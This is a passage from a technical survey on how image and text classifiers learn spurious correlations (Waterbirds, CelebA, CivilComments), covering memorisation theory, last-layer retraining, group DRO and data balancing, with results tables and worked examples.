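Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, the attribute matches the label in 950 of them, and the spurious feature has no noise. With a weight of 1 on that feature, all majority examples have a margin of 1 and need no memorising. The 50 exceptions have a margin of −1, so each must gain 2 through memorisation. Squaring that gain gives 4 per exception and a total of 200, in units of $1/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. A weight of 0.9 gives the minimum total, 190.

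When noise pushes an example's core feature too far in the wrong direction, a classifier that uses only that feature has to memorise the example. This happens in every group. The table compares the squared weight needed for memorisation. It omits the squared weight on the feature itself, which doesn't grow with the number of examples.

| Noise in the core feature ($\sigma_{\text{core}}$) | Examples the core feature gets wrong | Cost of using the core feature | Cost of using the spurious feature | Majority share above which the spurious feature is cheaper |
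|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | about 74 | 190 | 98% |
| 1 | 16% | about 460 | 190 | 87% |
| 2 | 31% | about 800 | 190 | 72% |

The feature that needs smaller weights is roughly the one that leaves fewer exceptions to memorise. With little noise, the core feature misclassifies 2% of the examples and the spurious feature 5%, so the classifier should use the core feature. With more noise, using the spurious feature and memorising its 50 exceptions needs much smaller weights than using the core feature.

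Memorising the minority training examples doesn't help on new examples, because their noise vectors are at right angles to the stored ones. A classifier that memorises these exceptions and otherwise uses only the spurious feature would have no training errors but would misclassify every new minority example.

Sagawa and colleagues prove this more generally. A classifier that uses the spurious feature needs a squared norm that grows with the number of minority examples, while one that uses the core feature needs a squared norm that grows with the size of the whole training set. Their main theorem also covers classifiers that combine the two features. It requires the minority groups to make up no more than one example in 2,001, far fewer than the one in 20 in Waterbirds. Under this condition and others on the noise, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model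 without noise inputs can stay below one quarter when trained on the reweighted loss. It can't memorise, and once all groups count equally, the attribute agrees with the label only half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label.

The core feature in the previous section's model was always right, so the widest-margin classifier ignored the attribute. A noisy core feature changes that result. But the bird in a Waterbirds image may not be noisy in this sense, since a person who knows birds can usually identify it. The difficulty may instead be that the rule for identifying it is complex. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that training might also avoid an accurate core feature if using it required large weights.

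*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives a related example, in which the core feature is fully correlated with the label but much weaker than the spurious feature, which matches the label in 90% of the training data. Without example-specific noise, the model first learned the spurious feature, then shifted to the core feature and classified new minority examples correctly. With such noise, it memorised the exceptions and kept relying on the spurious feature, because the training loss no longer pushed it to change.

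Bayat and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a linear model of this kind predicts the attribute for almost every new example. The failure on Waterbirds is much less extreme, as the ResNet-50 still recognised most new waterbirds on land.

### Why reweighting and subsampling differ

Reweighting and subsampling both give each group equal influence on the loss, but they have opposite effects in a large model. Reweighting keeps all the examples and changes how much each one counts, while subsampling randomly discards majority examples until every group is the same size as the smallest.

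The widest-margin classifier must satisfy one condition per training example, and none of these conditions includes the loss weights. A large linear model therefore approaches the same classifier with or without reweighting, although multiplying an example's loss by 62 can change how quickly training fits that example. This is consistent with the similar errors of about 42% and 44% on Waterbirds.

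Subsampling removes the advantage of using the spurious attribute. If only 50 of the 950 majority examples remain in the invented dataset, the attribute agrees with the label half the time, so using it does not reduce the penalty. The penalty would be 100 for memorising all 100 remaining examples and about 46 for using the core feature at $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, so training now favours the core feature.

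In the experiments, subsampling made larger models better on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. In Waterbirds, subsampling left only 224 images, 56 from each group.

A strong weight penalty also restores some of the benefit of reweighting, because it stops a large model from fitting every example. With this penalty, larger models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds, at least over the sizes tested, but a small model still did best on CelebA.

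Balancing classes instead of groups can also stop helping when neural networks are trained for a long time. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes either by drawing the rarer class more often or by giving it more weight in the loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy then collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. They think the networks overfit the minority group within the rarer class because the networks see its examples repeatedly. Stopping training at the right time seemed to prevent the collapse.

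The theory suggests an explanation for CivilComments that does not involve identity mentions. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.85 to 1 in the training data, so a model that always answers "non-toxic" is wrong on about 11% of them. If judging what a comment says leaves more exceptions than that, perhaps because raters disagree, answering "non-toxic" by default and memorising the toxic comments could be the easier solution. Giving the toxic comments more weight would not change this in a large enough model. Nobody has measured how difficult either solution is on real comments, though.

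Balancing does not always help a large model either. Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers learned the sum rule more often on imbalanced data, and did so again when the shortcut was the first number in the list instead of the largest. The researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and did not test subsampling. The contrast with Waterbirds probably comes from the core feature. Subsampling works well when the remaining images are enough to learn that feature, as they are when a pretrained network already supplies useful features of birds.

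### Larger models under ordinary training

A developer who doesn't know the groups can't reweight or subsample them. Pham, Chan and colleagues therefore studied the effect of model size under ERM in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT for text. The tasks were Waterbirds, hair colour in CelebA, lipstick in CelebA (with earrings as the spurious attribute), and MultiNLI (with negation words as the spurious attribute). They trained some networks from random weights and fine-tuned others from pretrained weights.

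Larger models did not do worse on the worst group in any of these settings. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on the two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, going from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error by about 18%. Among networks trained from random weights, size made almost no difference.

Part of the disagreement with Sagawa and colleagues comes from the different loss functions. Small models trained with reweighting avoid the shortcut, and a larger model can undo that gain by memorising. Under ERM, small models already rely on the shortcut, so there is little gain to undo. When Pham and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with random features under ERM, worst-group error fell at first, then stayed near 50% above roughly 1,000 features. This agrees fairly well with the earlier finding of poor results at every size.

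Increasing model size also meant different things in the two experiments. Adding random features on top of a fixed ResNet-18 gives the classifier more ways to separate individual images, but no new information about birds. A pretrained ResNet-152 also has more parameters, but its features are usually better. In the linear model, better features would mean less noise in the core feature and so fewer examples to memorise. This would explain why size helped only the pretrained networks on Waterbirds, since 4,795 images are probably too few for even a deep network to learn good bird features from scratch. It doesn't explain the CelebA results, where pretrained networks did not improve with size either.

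The gains reported by Pham and colleagues also started from a low base. In their comparison with group DRO, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of only 39.5% on Waterbirds, about 20 points below the figure in the original experiments. They used the same training settings for all model sizes within a series and averaged the errors over the last ten epochs, rather than choosing the best settings or stopping point for each model. Their results show that larger pretrained networks can be safer when training settings are fixed, but a well-tuned small network might close some of the gap.

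LaBonte and colleagues later tested larger pretrained models on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, training them until they fit the data closely. Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were suitably balanced. Without this balancing, they could do worse, so the finding that size never hurts under ERM doesn't hold in general. LaBonte and colleagues also attribute the harm from size in the 2020 paper to ordinary ERM, although it appeared with the reweighted loss.

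Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to written descriptions. Across all the models, the rank correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA but only 0.05 on UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious attributes. When they compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. Since the models had no training on either benchmark, memorising its minority examples can't have caused the lower accuracy. The correlation on CelebA may come from other differences, such as larger models having more training data.

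### Where a network stores the exceptions

In the linear model, each memorised example has its own direction in the weights. Real networks don't have a separate direction set aside for each example, so researchers look for memorisation by disabling parts of a trained network and checking which predictions change.

*FairDropout* (2025) applied this method to a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, using 100 minority examples and 100 others. It removed each example's most important neurons one at a time until the prediction flipped. Minority examples flipped after fewer removals. Removing their most important neurons also reduced worst-group accuracy on the training set less than removing those of other examples. This suggests that the network stored minority examples in a few neurons of little use elsewhere. The number of removals alone is weaker evidence, because an example close to the decision boundary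 flips after a small change whether or not the network has memorised it.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The researchers zeroed at most three channels (sets of weights that act as one filter), choosing those with the largest weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups but by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups.

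They also measured accuracy on new images to distinguish memorisation from general usefulness. Removing a channel that recognises waterbirds should affect accuracy on both training and new images, while removing one that stores individual training images should affect accuracy only on the training images. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the channels with the largest weights.

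| Channels set to zero | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 1.25 | 4.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 7.15 | 0.31 | 3.07 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 10.72 | 0.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |

The results for waterbirds on land look like memorisation, although a change of 10.72 points represents only six of the 56 training images. For landbirds on water, the difference between training and test images shrinks as more channels are removed, and it reverses slightly when three are removed.

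The network is also an odd choice for studying how a model fits its exceptions, because it had fit only about half of them. Its training accuracy was 47.8% on landbirds on water and 69.6% on waterbirds on land. On new images, these figures fell by only 12 to 13 points, to 35.7% and 57.0%. Most of its errors on these minority groups were already present in training, so memorisation can't account for them. The network that reached 100% training accuracy in the original Waterbirds experiments would be a better test.

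You and colleagues then tried to stop the network from depending on a few channels. They fine-tuned it alongside a copy of itself with the top 0.01% of channels set to zero, and trained the two to produce similar features. Average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9% over ten runs. But they had also changed the classification loss to squared error. With the usual cross-entropy loss, accuracy reached only 71.3%, less than half of the gain. Fine-tuning for ten epochs instead of twenty lowered accuracy to 55.0%. The method can work, but its success is only weak evidence that memorisation in those channels caused the original errors.

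Bayat and colleagues instead trained two networks on separate halves of the data and had each predict the labels of the half it had not seen. If a network mislabels an example it has not seen, a model that later fits that example may be memorising it. The researchers therefore increased the loss on such examples when training the final model. The method used no group annotations, even for choosing settings, and raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA.

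On CivilComments, it rose only from 67.2% to 68.1%, a gain about the size of the standard deviation between runs. The gain was larger when group annotations were used to choose settings, from 69.5% to 74.0%. The method also gives minority examples more influence in general, so even the large gains on images don't isolate the effect of memorisation. The weaker result on comments may have to do with their labels. A network can fail to predict an unseen comment's label because the comment doesn't fit a shortcut the network has learned, or because the raters disagreed. Increasing the loss on a disputed comment teaches the model nothing about identity mentions.

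## Retraining only the last layer: what the network had already learned

A network that misclassifies a puffin in a forest may be unable to tell puffins from songbirds, in which case it needs better features. Or it may recognise the puffin well enough but give more weight to the trees. Then it only needs to combine its existing features differently.

These two explanations can be tested separately because a typical classifier has two parts. A feature extractor $e$ turns the input into a list of numbers (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50), and a final linear layer combines them into a score:

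$$f(x)=w\cdot e(x)+b.$$

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson kept a trained network's extractor fixed and replaced only $w$ and $b$. If replacing them greatly improves worst-group accuracy, the extractor's output must already have contained the information needed to classify examples from the minority groups.

### Testing on birds alone

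Before retraining anything, Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether ordinary networks could recognise the birds without their backgrounds. They trained ResNet-50s by ERM on three versions of Waterbirds, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then tested each network on the usual composite images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

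| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, composites | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on images with grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on such images, so the other networks were close to the best one could expect. Both types of bird had the same grey background, so the networks must have used the birds themselves. This was true even of the network trained without minority groups, although the background had perfectly predicted the type of bird in its training images.

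The networks also seemed to process the bird and the background almost independently. The score for a composite was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, a pattern the researchers call logit additivity. Suppose a puffin contributes 2 points towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes 3 points towards "landbird". The network would classify the composite as a landbird, but the puffin alone as a waterbird. On the test images, the composite's score correlated more strongly with the bird's score than with the background's, so the bird already had the larger influence overall.

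In another experiment, the networks had to classify the background, and the bird became the spurious attribute. With a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on composites and 93.1% on backgrounds alone, similar to the results for classifying birds. The pretrained network therefore used birds as a shortcut for backgrounds about as readily as it used backgrounds as a shortcut for birds. This counts against the idea that it relies on backgrounds mainly because they are simpler. After pretraining on ImageNet, the network may extract both about equally easily, even if backgrounds are simpler to describe.

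### The retraining procedure

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, then freeze the feature extractor.
2. Compute the features of held-out examples with known groups, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep all examples from the smallest group and randomly draw the same number from each of the others.
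4. Discard the old final layer and fit a logistic regression to this balanced subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the resulting weights.

With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, each logistic regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot e(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

The second term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. To choose its strength $\lambda$, the researchers fit the layer on half of the validation set and measured worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the layer on the full validation set.

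The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has 532. A linear classifier with 2,048 features can usually fit that many labels perfectly, even if they are random. The penalty reduces the risk of overfitting, and without it worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CivilComments, where a comment can belong to several groups, the procedure assigns each comment to the smallest group that contains it.

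### Results on the two datasets

Kirichenko and colleagues compare the method with ERM and group DRO, using a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and BERT for CivilComments. They score CivilComments on the 16 overlapping groups of the WILDS version.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
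| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining only the last layer matched the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on the worst group. Group DRO needs group labels for the full training set, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the validation set. Both methods lowered average accuracy.

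The comparison somewhat favors last-layer retraining, because it fits the new layer on validation images that the other methods use only to choose settings. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. To check how much the extra data mattered, the researchers also fitted the layer on balanced subsets of the training set. In another variant, they trained the extractor without the minority groups, so it had not seen any minority examples before they fitted the last layer.

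| Examples used to train the extractor | Examples used to refit the last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | Held-out examples | 92.9% | 70.1% |
| Full training set | Training examples | 90.2% | 58.0% |
| Training set without minority groups | Training examples | 89.9% | 66.5% |

On Waterbirds, the extra images account for little of the gain. On CivilComments, reusing training comments to retrain the last layer barely improved on ERM, but training the feature extractor without the minority groups raised accuracy by 8.5 points. With its original last layer, that network scored only 8.4% on the worst group.

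Memorisation is one possible explanation. The features of a minority example that the extractor trained on may differ from those of a new example in the same group. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features for Waterbirds and found such a difference. A last layer fitted to those training examples then learns a rule that works less well on new ones.

The improvement on CivilComments may have little to do with identity mentions. A group-balanced subset has a much larger share of toxic comments than the original data, so retraining the last layer on it also corrects the imbalance between the labels. Retraining reached 70.1%, less than a point above the 69.2% that Koh and colleagues reached with a smaller model by balancing the labels alone.

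### Features the network never learned from the dataset

High accuracy after retraining shows that the core feature is linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the extracted features can predict the label without relying on the spurious attribute. It does not show that the original last layer used the core feature, or that the network learned the feature from the dataset with the spurious correlation.

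Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on images made of two parts. The spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top, and the core feature was an object at the bottom that was harder to classify. When each digit always appeared with the same class of object in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Yet retraining only the last layer let them classify the bottom half with about 99% accuracy when it showed a handwritten 7 or 9.

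These results only partly show that the networks had learned about the bottom half and then ignored it. As a control, the researchers trained an extractor only on the top half, and retraining its last layer still gave 92.5% on the 7s and 9s and 92.1% on pictures of coats and dresses. Features for telling 0 from 1 evidently carry over to other simple shapes. So on the 7s and 9s, only the seven points between 92% and 99% are evidence that the first network had learned something extra about the bottom half. With coats and dresses, or with cars and trucks, there was no clear difference from the control when the correlation was perfect. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the networks did better than the control on all three tasks, so they had learned about the core feature even though the simple one nearly always predicted the label.

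Varying the pretraining provides a similar control for Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50s with different starting weights, each with its last layer refitted on held-out images.

| Starting weights | Extractor trained on the dataset | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet | No | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Random | Yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |

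An extractor pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on Waterbirds came within about four points of one that was also trained on Waterbirds. An extractor trained on Waterbirds from random weights did barely better than chance. ERM on 4,795 images therefore produced few bird features that a linear layer could use, and most of what retraining recovers on this dataset came from ImageNet. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, ERM did produce useful features from scratch, despite the correlation between gender and hair colour.

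For pretrained networks on Waterbirds, the tests with grey backgrounds give better evidence of what the networks used than retraining does, because the tests left the original last layer in place. They show that the networks relied on the bird as well as the background.

### How much robust training improves the features

Group DRO trains every layer, so it could help by improving the feature extractor, the last layer or both. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated these effects in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by retraining the last layer after each training method. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was almost 22 points higher than ERM's before retraining (90.6% against 68.8%) but slightly lower afterwards (90.0% against 91.1%).

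They ran the same comparison on six datasets, including CivilComments, and also tested methods that give more weight to rare groups or rare classes. After retraining, none of the methods beat ERM by more than one or two points. The best group DRO runs had apparently already found a nearly optimal last layer, since retraining did not improve them except on a satellite-image dataset whose test images were taken in later years than its training images. Most other group DRO runs did poorly on the worst group by the end of training, but retraining greatly improved their results, so the features had remained useful even though the last layer had got worse.

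This explains why group DRO needs careful tuning to reach a score that logistic regression can match. The experiment shows only that a linear layer can do about equally well with either set of features, so group DRO may still change the extractor.

The choice of pretrained network mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds with different architectures and starting weights. Under ERM, many had worst-group accuracies near 20%, and these had little relation to average accuracy. After retraining, models with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy too. The highest worst-group accuracy was 97.2%, from a large convolutional network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. If the test set still contained the mislabeled songbirds (about 7% of its "waterbirds on land"), the network must have learned to call most of them waterbirds, so its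 features were detailed enough for it to learn exceptions for individual species.

A similar network scored 94.0% before its extractor was trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. The larger version of ImageNet includes many of the dataset's bird species as classes, so the network had already learned to tell them apart. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

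The researchers also found that networks trained without a penalty on large weights did worse on the worst group in Waterbirds and CelebA, but were among the best after retraining the last layer. The penalty had apparently helped the last layer rely less on the spurious attribute without making the core feature easier to read. By contrast, hiding random blocks of the training images lowered accuracy on Waterbirds even after retraining. The researchers suggest this is because a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background.

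### Retraining with fewer group labels

Last-layer retraining needs a group label for every held-out example, and a developer who hasn't noticed the shortcut won't have those labels. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tests retraining on data balanced by class instead of by group.

Their version of CivilComments has only four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the eight identities. Combining the identities hides differences between them, so these scores can't be compared with the 70.1% above. Izmailov and colleagues use the same four groups. In the table, "whole network" means ERM with balanced classes on the training and held-out data together, and the other rows retrain or fine-tune only the last layer.

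| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CivilComments, four groups | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, balanced classes | 81.9% | 61.4% | 67.2% |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 57.6% | 41.9% |
| Last layer, balanced classes | 92.6% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Last layer, balanced groups | 92.4% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| Last layer, examples chosen by disagreement | 93.0% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Last layer, randomly chosen examples | 91.1% | 80.5% | 80.2% |

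On CivilComments, balancing the two classes accounts for nearly all of the gain, and also using identity mentions adds only 1.4 points. This supports the suspicion that last-layer retraining mostly corrects for the rarity of toxic comments. On CelebA, balancing the groups matters much more, because blond men remain rare even when blond and non-blond people are equally common.

The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks because the backgrounds in the validation set are balanced. Class-balanced retraining on this set therefore breaks the correlation without using group labels, but someone had to know the backgrounds to build the set. Even retraining without any balancing reached 88.0%.

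LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried a more realistic split. They trained the network on 95% of the training data and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing only the classes in both steps. Compared with class-balanced ERM, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, by up to 17 points across their experiments, but lowered it on MultiNLI. They used no group labels, even to choose settings.

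The reason is unclear, since the held-out 5% has the same spurious correlation as the rest. In Waterbirds, it would contain about three waterbirds on land. One possibility is that the network hasn't memorised the held-out examples, so their features are more representative of new data. LaBonte and colleagues leave the question open.

They also developed a method that selects the held-out examples on which the trained network and an earlier version of it disagree most, obtains class labels for them, and fine-tunes the last layer on them. It can work with as few as 20 class labels, although it also uses a small set of group labels to choose settings. The selected examples included a larger share of minority examples, but on CivilComments, choosing examples at random worked at least as well, so finding minority examples can't explain the method's success there.

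Choosing the comments that the trained network got most badly wrong was much less effective, with a worst-group accuracy of 62.7%. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that these may be the hardest or noisiest examples. In CivilComments, many would be comments that raters disagree on.

Ravuru and Srivastava used text patterns they had found automatically in place of group labels. For each pattern that BERT relied on, such as religious keywords or insults, they drew equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without it. They then refitted the last layer on the pooled comments. Over three runs, worst-group accuracy on the 16 groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. With RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%.

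The 71.8% is slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human annotations, but the result varied by about two points between runs, and the retraining started from a better ERM model. The automatic groups therefore seem to work about as well as the annotated ones. Part of the gain again probably comes from balancing the classes. Ravuru and Srivastava also built groups from the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity. These words were all insults, and none named an identity. Retraining on those groups still raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8% on average, with a standard deviation of almost seven points.

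### When a new last layer is not enough

A linear layer can remove the influence of the background only if the features keep it sufficiently separate from the bird. Suppose the bird is $c$ and the background is $a$, each +1 or −1. If the extractor outputs $c$ and $c+a$, a linear layer can use the first number. If it outputs $a$ and $ca$, multiplying the two recovers the bird exactly, because $a\cdot ca=c$, but no weighted sum does. Low accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the core feature, since another layer might still extract it.

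Logit additivity suggests that the features in Waterbirds are closer to the separable case, but the separation is incomplete. The pretrained ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the dataset's correlation, yet its worst-group accuracy dropped from 95.5% on grey images to 75.2% on composites. The features it used to recognise birds must also have responded to forests and lakes. The segmentation networks discussed earlier showed a similar leak.

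Retraining reduced this kind of interference in ordinary photographs but didn't remove it. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer for nine broad classes of objects. When they replaced the backgrounds of test images, 87.5% of the network's predictions stayed the same. After they refitted the layer on objects with random backgrounds, 92.4% did.

Reliance on texture was harder to correct and required changing the feature extractor as well. ImageNet networks tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict, and this one classified by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised the share to 34.0%, while training a whole network on the same kind of images gave 81.4%.

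Retraining only the last layer has a similar limit on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for language inference. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained classifiers on groups based on cues such as negation and shared words, then tested the classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shared words. With RoBERTa, retraining only the last layer was no better than ERM. With BERT, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and made worst-group accuracy much worse. The best method that trained the whole network improved BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points.

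Ravuru and Srivastava argue that a new last layer can't correct for syntactic patterns that are spread across three classes. But Kirichenko and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy on the same training dataset from 65.9% to 74.7% when they balanced held-out sentence pairs by the presence of negation. The results may differ because a negation word is easy to separate from the rest of a sentence, whereas "the doctor saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the doctor" contain the same words, and a model has to represent their order to tell them apart.

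## Changing the training data or its weights

Last-layer retraining uses balanced data to correct only the last layer of a trained network. Researchers can also balance the data before they train the whole network, by making rare examples count more, discarding common ones or editing the images. If the architecture and starting weights stay the same, a change in worst-group accuracy must come from the data or the training settings. Researchers can therefore also use each method to test how much the dataset contributes to the shortcut.

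### One update of group DRO

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, but which group is worst can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues handle this by giving each group a weight $q_g$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. With $L_g(\theta)$ as the average loss on group $g$, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

For any fixed set of losses, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group, so the solution is the same as before. Training alternates between two updates. It first raises the weights of groups with high losses,

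$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta_q L_{g'}}},$$

and then takes an ordinary gradient step on $\theta$ with the new weights. The table works through one weight update with invented losses and a deliberately large step size of $\eta_q=0.5$.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | $e^{0.5L_g}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 25% | 1.05 | 16.2% |
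| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 25% | 1.16 | 17.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.9 | 25% | 1.57 | 24.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 25% | 2.72 | 41.8% |

With these losses, waterbirds on land would contribute only 12% of the average loss that ERM minimises, because there are so few of them. After this one update, they contribute 74% of the weighted loss. A step size of 0.01 would raise their weight only to 25.3%, and 50 such updates would raise it to 41.8% if the losses stayed the same. In real training the losses change, and another group may start to gain weight once the model improves on waterbirds on land.

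An earlier algorithm used only the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. They prove that their gradual version approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the losses are convex, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the evidence for those models is experimental.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

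Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with both methods under several settings.

| Training | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 epochs, standard weight penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| 1 epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Strong penalty with group adjustment | – | 90.5% | 93.7% |
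| Best settings found | 63.7% | 91.4% | 93.5% |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" concludes that group DRO does no better than ERM when a network fits the whole training set. This is true of CelebA, where both methods reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy, and nearly true of MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO with standard settings beat ERM by 17 points, far more than sampling error can explain. The weights can evidently affect which solution a network reaches, but not reliably.

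The weights matter less as the training loss approaches zero, because a model with no loss on any example is optimal for every choice of weights. The logistic loss shows how this happens. When an example has a large margin $m$, its pull on the model's weights is roughly $e^{-m}$. Multiplying its loss by 62, the ratio between the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds, gives

$$62\,e^{-m}\approx e^{-(m-4.1)}.$$

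The weighted example now has as large a gradient as an unweighted one whose margin is 4.1 lower. This difference matters a lot early in training, when margins are around zero, but little once they reach 40 or 50. Group DRO's own weights also nearly stop changing. If all the losses are below 0.001, an update with a step size of 0.01 changes them by about one part in 100,000.

Early stopping or a strong weight penalty keeps the training loss above zero, and the example weights then determine which training examples the network gets wrong. Under the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Group DRO also had higher average training accuracy, at 99.1% against 97.6%. The ResNet-50 could therefore fit nearly all the rare images under this penalty, but ERM did not fit them because those images had little effect on its objective.

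Fitting the rare images still doesn't guarantee good results on new ones. In the group DRO run with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. The group adjustment compensates by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C=2$, the best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the smallest group keeps gaining weight even after its training loss has fallen to the level of the others.

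A simpler method, upweighting, draws all four groups equally often throughout training. With tuned settings, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, achieving 24 of the 28 points that group DRO gained over ERM. Group DRO's adaptive weights mattered more on MultiNLI, where upweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM, and group DRO scored 77.7%. Upweighting's fixed weights seem to have overemphasised the rarest group there. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

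### Balancing labels or groups

Waterbirds and CivilComments both have imbalanced labels as well as a spurious correlation. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balancing only the labels with balancing the groups. They tested both approaches with subsampling and with reweighting, which here meant drawing the rarer examples more often. For CivilComments, they list the four coarser groups, which combine all eight identities.

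The group sizes show that balancing the labels leaves the spurious correlation in place. The sizes for balanced labels are the expected values after subsampling.

| Group | Original training set | Labels balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 56 |
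| Non-toxic, identity mentioned | 90,337 | about 11,600 | 12,731 |
| Non-toxic, no identity mentioned | 148,186 | about 19,000 | 12,731 |
| Toxic, identity mentioned | 17,784 | 17,784 | 12,731 |
| Toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 12,731 | 12,731 |

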